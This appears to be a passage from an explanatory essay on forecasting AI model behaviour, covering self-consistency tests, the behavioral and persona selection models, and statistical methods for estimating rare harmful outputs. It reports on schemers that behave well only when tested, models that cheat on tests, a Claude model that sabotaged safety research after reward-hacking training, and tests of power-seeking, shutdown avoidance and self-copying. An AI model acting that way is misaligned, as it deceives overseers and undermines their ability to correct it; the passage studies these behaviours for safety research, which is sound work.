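Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions that were short, clear and either important or easy to answer, such as whether it is all right to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p*ₖ is the proportion of answers in group *k*, the spread is

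*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

and *e*ᴴ gives the effective number of positions. A model that takes one position every time scores 1, and a model that divides its answers evenly between two positions scores 2. The average for 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them released in 2026, was about 1.06.

This is good evidence that these models rarely contradict themselves on such questions, but not that they are coherent in general, because Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse. They also admit that their idea of a clear-cut answer resembles what developers train models to say.

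### Different motives behind the same training

To forecast what a model will do in new circumstances, we need some idea of what connects its past behaviour to its future behaviour, such as a motive. The *behavioral selection model* is an attempt to work out which motives training is likely to produce. It treats training as a selection process in which patterns of thought that lead to high-scoring behaviour survive and gain influence over what the finished system does.

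Several motives can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. Suppose a railway company hires three drivers for a month's trial and will keep those who are punctual. Ann wants to pass the trial. Ben wants a permanent post because he hopes eventually to control the whole line. Carl just hates being late. All three are punctual, so the company keeps them all.

They may behave very differently afterwards. Ann may slow down once nobody records her times. Ben will probably stay punctual until he has enough authority to do as he likes. Carl will stay punctual, but he may pass a danger signal to avoid a delay. In the behavioral selection model, Ann is a *fitness-seeker*, who wants the reward or the selection itself, and Ben is a *schemer*, who wants to be selected as a means to power. Carl is a *kludge*, with a collection of narrower aims that happened to score well in training.

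The same distinction applies to models that cheat on tests. A model that cheats because its aim is a high score may invent new ways of cheating when it gets the chance. A model that has learned only a few tricks that worked in training is less likely to do so.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite motives can fit everything an agent ever does. The problem is less severe for the three drivers, because their motives fit the same behaviour only during the trial. An observer who assumes the drivers are competent could tell Ann from Carl by removing the clock. Ben is harder to detect, because he has a reason to behave well whenever he recognises that he is being tested.

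The behavioral selection model lists possible motives but doesn't establish which of them a particular AI system has. Its author says that the model leaves out reflection, and that reflection might be the main influence on an AI system's motives. The author also expects motives to change during use, particularly if AI systems gain better memories and communicate more with one another. A forecast based only on what training rewarded could then become outdated.

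### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a different basis for forecasting. It suggests that we can understand an AI assistant as something like a character in a story that the language model is writing. Anthropic's summary, also titled *The persona selection model*, explains that a model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including dialogue and fiction, which requires learning to imitate the people and characters in them. Later training makes one of these characters, the Assistant, more knowledgeable and helpful but doesn't fundamentally change what kind of thing it is.

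If this is right, we can forecast a model's behaviour by asking what sort of person would behave as it did in training. Anthropic found that when it trained its model Claude to cheat on programming tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Cheating has little to do with world domination, but a person who cheats may be malicious in other ways. When Anthropic asked for the cheating during training, Claude did not express that desire. Someone who cheats on request need not be malicious, just as a child who plays a bully in a school play need not be a bully.

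The two training procedures rewarded similar cheating but had different effects, so a forecaster would have needed to know more than which acts earned high scores. However, Anthropic presents the persona selection model as an explanation of these results, not as a theory that predicted them. Nadaf's failure to reproduce the similar contrast between insecure and educational code is another reason for caution. The model could also fit opposite outcomes, since a malicious character might sabotage research or behave impeccably to avoid suspicion. To test the model, a forecaster has to say in advance which of these to expect.

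Anthropic has two doubts about the persona selection model. The first is whether it is complete, since later training may also give the system goals that don't belong to the character. The full post, which appeared on a forum as *the persona selection model*, describes a range of views on this. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which an alien agent uses the Assistant as a mask and can make it serve the agent's own ends. At the other end, the language model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own. The second doubt is whether the persona selection model will remain accurate, because developers are doing more and more later training, which could make assistants less like characters from human writing.

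Experiments by Graham and colleagues suggest that narrow training doesn't always produce a stable character. They asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code to describe itself 20 times and got five incompatible identities. When asked whether it had goals that its developers did not intend, it said in one answer that it always strove for power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Another version had been trained on harmless-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often identified itself as Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?", a mistake that an actor playing Hitler would not make.

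The model trained on insecure code also did worse at school mathematics, so general damage may explain some of its contradictions. The model trained on Hitler's biography did no worse at mathematics. Such models either switch between several characters or have no stable character. In both cases, the model may have no single overall aim, even if a particular run shows a clear one.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

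A developer can also forecast behaviour without any theory of motives, by sampling it. The main difficulty is scale. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of every 10,000, and the answers are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* answers contains them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. After 100,000 prompts from the public, the chance is about 99.995 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

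Some prompts are much more dangerous than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a given behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. They then used the most dangerous prompts in the test to predict how much more dangerous the worst prompt in a larger collection would be.

Jones and colleagues relied on a regularity in these extreme probabilities. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻². The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10^−0.5, or about 32 per cent. The factor need not be one half, but the method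 assumes that it is the same each time. They estimated it from the ten most dangerous prompts in each test.

The researchers tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models that Anthropic had released in 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50 (10^1.7), so some of the other forecasts were very wrong. Forecasts that are too low are less safe than those that are too high, and the method's were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

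Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied its standing instructions, which told it to be, for example, a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose the bad option under the worst instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the bad option the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model might act differently when doing real work.

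Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The estimated rate for the original model is

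(100 / 500) / 2,000 = 1 in 10,000.

The paper reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related approach to 12 models, estimating how often each consumes extreme amounts of computing power. The estimates differed substantially between models and between collections of prompts, so a rate describes a model only in combination with the prompts it receives. Jones and colleagues assumed that the prompts in the test and in later use would be of the same kind, but people who want dangerous information will change their prompts when the old ones fail. The team also checked its forecasts only for collections up to about a thousand times as large as the test, whereas companies receive billions of prompts.

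### Rates, tendencies and single acts

A forecaster who has enough samples and a representative collection of prompts can predict that one answer in 10,000 will contain dangerous instructions without knowing why the model gives such answers. Forecasters can likewise predict yearly murder totals without knowing why each murder happens. The predicted rate of dangerous answers doesn't identify which answers will be dangerous.

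Suppose instead that a company wants to know whether an AI model would resist being switched off if it ran the company's computers, a position it has never been in. Samples from ordinary conversations can't answer this question about the model's tendencies unless something carries over to the new situation. The behavioral and persona selection models are proposals about what might carry over. Even a correct forecast may not include the details, just as Yudkowsky's forecast that Kasparov would win didn't include his moves.

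Predicting a single act requires much more information. For a question with a short answer, an operator who has the weights, the exact prompt, the seed and control over the order of floating-point additions can run a copy and see what the original will output. A user who has none of these can at best know how often each answer occurs. An agent that works for a week on the internet is harder to predict, even for the operator, because it will read pages and messages that nobody has written yet. With complete records, the operator could rerun the week afterwards to find out why the agent acted as it did.
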